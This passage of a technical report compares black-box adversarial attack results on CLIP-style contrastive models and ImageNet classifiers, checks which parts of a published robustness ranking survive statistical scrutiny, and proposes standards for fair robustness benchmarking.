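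Some datasets favour a model by design. ImageNet-A consists of photos that an ordinary ResNet-50 gets wrong, so that model's accuracy on it had to be close to zero. Wang and colleagues report 0.8% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 22.8% for CLIP's ResNet-50.

### Attacking only correctly labelled images

Each of the six models in Botocan and colleagues' study had its own sample of correctly labelled images, so the selection effect described for GroupViT in section 2 applies to all of them. Clean accuracy ranged from 31.87% for GroupViT to 80.87% for ResNet-50.

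The formula from section 1 converts the untargeted success rates to robust accuracy. For ALIGN, the attack failed on 1% of the images, so robust accuracy is 54.42% × 1%, or about 0.5%. The other untargeted rates are the estimates from section 2, so the robust accuracies calculated from them are approximate. The last column gives the targeted rate with a 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Untargeted success | Robust accuracy | Targeted success |
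|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 54.4% | 99% | 0.5% | 74% (65 to 82) |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 56.0% | about 78% | about 12% | 68% (58 to 76) |
| GroupViT | 31.9% | about 65% | about 11% | about 55% (45 to 64) |
| AltCLIP | 69.9% | about 65% | about 24% | about 50% (40 to 60) |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | about 50% | about 40% | 45% (36 to 55) |
| VAN-base | 80.2% | about 30% | about 56% | 25% (18 to 34) |

GroupViT looks more robust than CLIP when measured by attack success rate, but its clean accuracy is lower, so it gets no more images right under attack.

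The intervals come from Wilson's formula, where $p$ is the success rate, $n$ the number of images and $z$ = 1.96:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The interval for ALIGN's 99% untargeted rate is 94.6% to 99.8%. The model's robust accuracy is therefore between 0.1% and 3%, which is very low even at the upper end.

#### Which parts of the ranking survive

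Botocan and colleagues rank the models from most to least secure as VAN-base, ResNet-50, AltCLIP, GroupViT, CLIP and ALIGN. With 100 images per model and success rates near 50%, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points between two models could plausibly be due to chance.

VAN-base's 20-point lead over ResNet-50 passes this test for both kinds of attack. AltCLIP's 18-point lead over CLIP also looks real. ALIGN's last place is reliable for untargeted attacks, where it trails CLIP by about 21 points, but the six-point gap for targeted attacks could easily be chance.

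GroupViT's position between AltCLIP and CLIP is uncertain, since it is about five points from one and at most 13 from the other. The gap between ResNet-50 and AltCLIP is only about five points for targeted attacks and perhaps 15 for untargeted ones. A gap that is barely significant at the 95% level is weak evidence of a real difference, because six models make 15 pairs, and we would expect nearly one pair to show a significant gap even if all six models were equally robust.

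#### Shared images or all images

Li and colleagues tested every target model on the same 5,000 photos, which all the models had labelled correctly. The margin of error is at most about 1.4 points.

This works less well when one of the models has low accuracy. With GroupViT included, no more than 32% of ImageNet could qualify, and those photos would probably be easy for every model, so all the models would look more robust than they are on ordinary pictures. Attacking a random sample of all images and reporting robust accuracy avoids this problem. It takes little extra computation because images that a model already mislabels need no attack.

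### Are contrastive models weaker than ImageNet classifiers?

Both classifiers did better than all four contrastive models. Botocan and colleagues suggest this is because a classifier trained on ImageNet learns features specific to its 1,000 classes, which forces the attacker to change more pixels. If so, models that can handle new tasks may be less robust as a result. But the classifiers also differ from the contrastive models in architecture and training data.

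Wang and colleagues made a closer comparison by matching CLIP encoders with ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture type. The table gives accuracy before any attack, under NES, and under MIM, a transfer attack they generated using a ResNet-152. Both attacks used 1,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Architecture | Classifier, clean | Classifier, NES | Classifier, transfer | CLIP, clean | CLIP, NES | CLIP, transfer |
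|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 57.9% | 47.9% | 59.9% | 30.5% | 52.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 76.2% | 57.5% | 44.5% | 62.3% | 36.2% | 54.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 72.0% | 76.5% | 63.4% | 41.0% | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 75.5% | 79.3% | 66.9% | 42.8% | 62.6% |

The query attack did more damage to CLIP than to the classifiers. It made the classifiers mislabel roughly 9% to 25% of the images they had labelled correctly before the attack, and CLIP 35% to 49%. Lower clean accuracy can't explain this difference, because the percentages count only images that each model had initially labelled correctly.

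Under the transfer attack, CLIP's ResNets did better than the classifiers, while its transformers lost about the same share of their accuracy as the classifiers did. The surrogate, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, probably explains the ResNet result. It is much more similar to an ordinary ResNet-50 than to CLIP's version, so its perturbations should transfer better to the classifier.

BIM, a gradient attack that uses the model's weights and takes many small steps, reduced the classifiers to at most 2.1% accuracy and CLIP to 0%. So nearly every image can be changed to fool either kind of model, but such changes seem harder to find by querying a classifier than by querying CLIP.

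#### An exaggerated difference

Wang and colleagues also report the median size of the smallest change that fools each model. Under NES, the median was 0.027 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.003 for CLIP's, a ninefold difference.

The median covers all the images, and those that a model mislabels without an attack presumably count as zero. CLIP's ResNet-50 mislabels 40% of the images, so its median image is easier to attack than five sixths of those it labels correctly. The ordinary ResNet-50 mislabels 24%, so its median image is easier to attack than about two thirds of those it labels correctly. The ninefold difference therefore reflects clean accuracy as well as robustness.

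#### What DPAttack's results add

Liu and colleagues' results with DPAttack seem to contradict this. The next table compares the dynamic variant's success rates on CLIPA (from section 4) with its rates on two ImageNet classifiers, under the same limit and with the same number of images.

| Queries | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/32 classifier, ImageNet | CLIPA ViT-H/14, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
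| 50 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 66.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 92.0% | 84.5% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 78.5% |

How robust CLIPA seems depends on the attack and how many queries it is allowed. Under the newer attack, CLIPA looks weaker than the ViT-B/32 classifier at 50 queries but much stronger at 500. The older attack, ADBA, had its lowest success rate on CLIPA at all four query budgets.

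The three columns don't isolate the effect of contrastive training. CLIPA has a much larger encoder than the classifiers and takes 336-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones. ObjectNet also has 313 categories to ImageNet's 1,000, and having fewer categories makes untargeted attacks harder. These results therefore don't refute the finding of Wang and colleagues, whose models were much better matched.

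It is unclear whether CLIP's weakness comes from its image encoder or from using text prompts as a classifier. Wang and colleagues also found CLIP more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, but the classifiers in that comparison had a final layer trained on CIFAR-10 and CLIP did not. A better test would be to add a final layer trained on ImageNet to CLIP's frozen encoder, then run the same attack with that layer and with the prompts. If the trained layer made CLIP about as robust as the classifiers, the weakness would come from the prompts.

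### Which results can be compared

The retrieval studies in section 5 mostly counted an attack as successful if a photo's own captions no longer ranked first. *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) reports COCO results as R@10, the share of queries with a correct match in the first ten results. Pushing every correct match out of the first ten is harder for the attacker, and neither measure can be converted to a classification success rate.

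The table sets out the main black-box tests in this report. The last column lists results that are similar enough in design to compare.

| Study or attack | Attacker uses | Images | Change allowed | Queries per image | Measure | Comparable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botocan and colleagues | Scores | ImageNet, 100 per model | Up to 16 pixels | 30,000 | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | AltCLIP and CLIP |
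| Wang and colleagues, NES | Scores | ImageNet, 1,000 | 8/255 | Not in main text | Accuracy | Each CLIP and its matching classifier |
| CLIPure's Square Attack test | Scores | 13 datasets, 512 each | 8/255 | Not stated | Accuracy | CLIP and CLIPure-Diff |
| *Adversarial Illusions* | Embeddings | ImageNet, 100 (50 for Titan) | 16/255 | 100,000 | Chosen label | ImageBind and AudioCLIP |
| SPOOK | Embeddings | White canvas, 1,000 targets | No limit | 50,000 | Chosen prompt ranks first | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 |
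| Liu and colleagues | Top label | ObjectNet, 200 | 0.05 | Up to 40,000 | Any wrong label | DPAttack and ADBA on CLIPA |
| SGA | Surrogate | Flickr30K | 2/255 and caption words | None | Captions lose first place | HQA-VLAttack |
| HQA-VLAttack | Surrogate | Flickr30K | 2/255 and caption words | None | Captions lose first place | SGA |
| MAA | Surrogate | Flickr30K | 4/255 and caption words | None | Captions lose first place | Its own surrogates and targets |
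| SCAM | Nothing | 1,162 photos of objects with notes | One note | None | Note's word beats the object | Its 99 encoders |

Only one comparison, SGA with HQA-VLAttack, is between different studies, and even these two attacks choose replacement words differently. MAA uses the same photos and several of the same encoders, but twice the perturbation limit. Every other comparison is within a single study.

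ALIGN, AltCLIP and GroupViT appear only in Botocan and colleagues' row. No other test here can confirm or correct their places in the ranking.

### What a fair ranking needs

Li and colleagues wrote their guidelines for transfer attacks on ordinary classifiers, but most of them apply equally to contrastive models. The researchers restore each target model's normal preprocessing, limit perturbations to 8/255 for L-infinity and 5 for L2, run every attack for 100 steps and publish the file names of their test images. They report accuracy instead of success rates because this makes it easier to add new models. A fair success rate often requires images that every model labels correctly, so each new model could change the sample.

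They also repeat each attack with several surrogates and report the average, best and worst results. A ranking based on one surrogate may reflect only how closely each target resembles that surrogate, as in the comparison between CLIP and the ResNet classifiers.

For a zero-shot model, a study should report at least the following:

- The exact weights. "ResNet-50" had 80.9% clean accuracy in Botocan and colleagues' test and 76.1% in Wang and colleagues', which almost certainly means two different sets of weights.
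- The full list of labels and every prompt template.
- The images, how the researchers selected them, and the clean accuracy on the whole test set.
- The preprocessing, the point at which the attacker changes the image, and the size limit in units that others can convert.
- What the attacker sees, how many queries each image gets, and the results at several query budgets.
- How the researchers chose the target labels, if the attack is targeted.
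- The number of successes and failures, robust accuracy over all images, and a confidence interval.

To rank models, researchers need to keep the images, labels, size limit and query budget the same for every model. Prompts are harder to standardise, because a wording that suits one model may disadvantage another. Testing each model with one shared template and with its designers' recommended prompts would show whether the ranking depends on the wording. Using at least two attacks would also help, since DPAttack and ADBA gave conflicting results for CLIPA.

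A study needs more images to detect a smaller difference between models. If each model is tested on a separate sample, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 55% requires about 1,560 images per model. At 30,000 queries per image, that could take 47 million queries per model. Using the same images for every model reduces the number needed if the models tend to fail on the same ones. Stopping each attack at its first success saves many of the queries.
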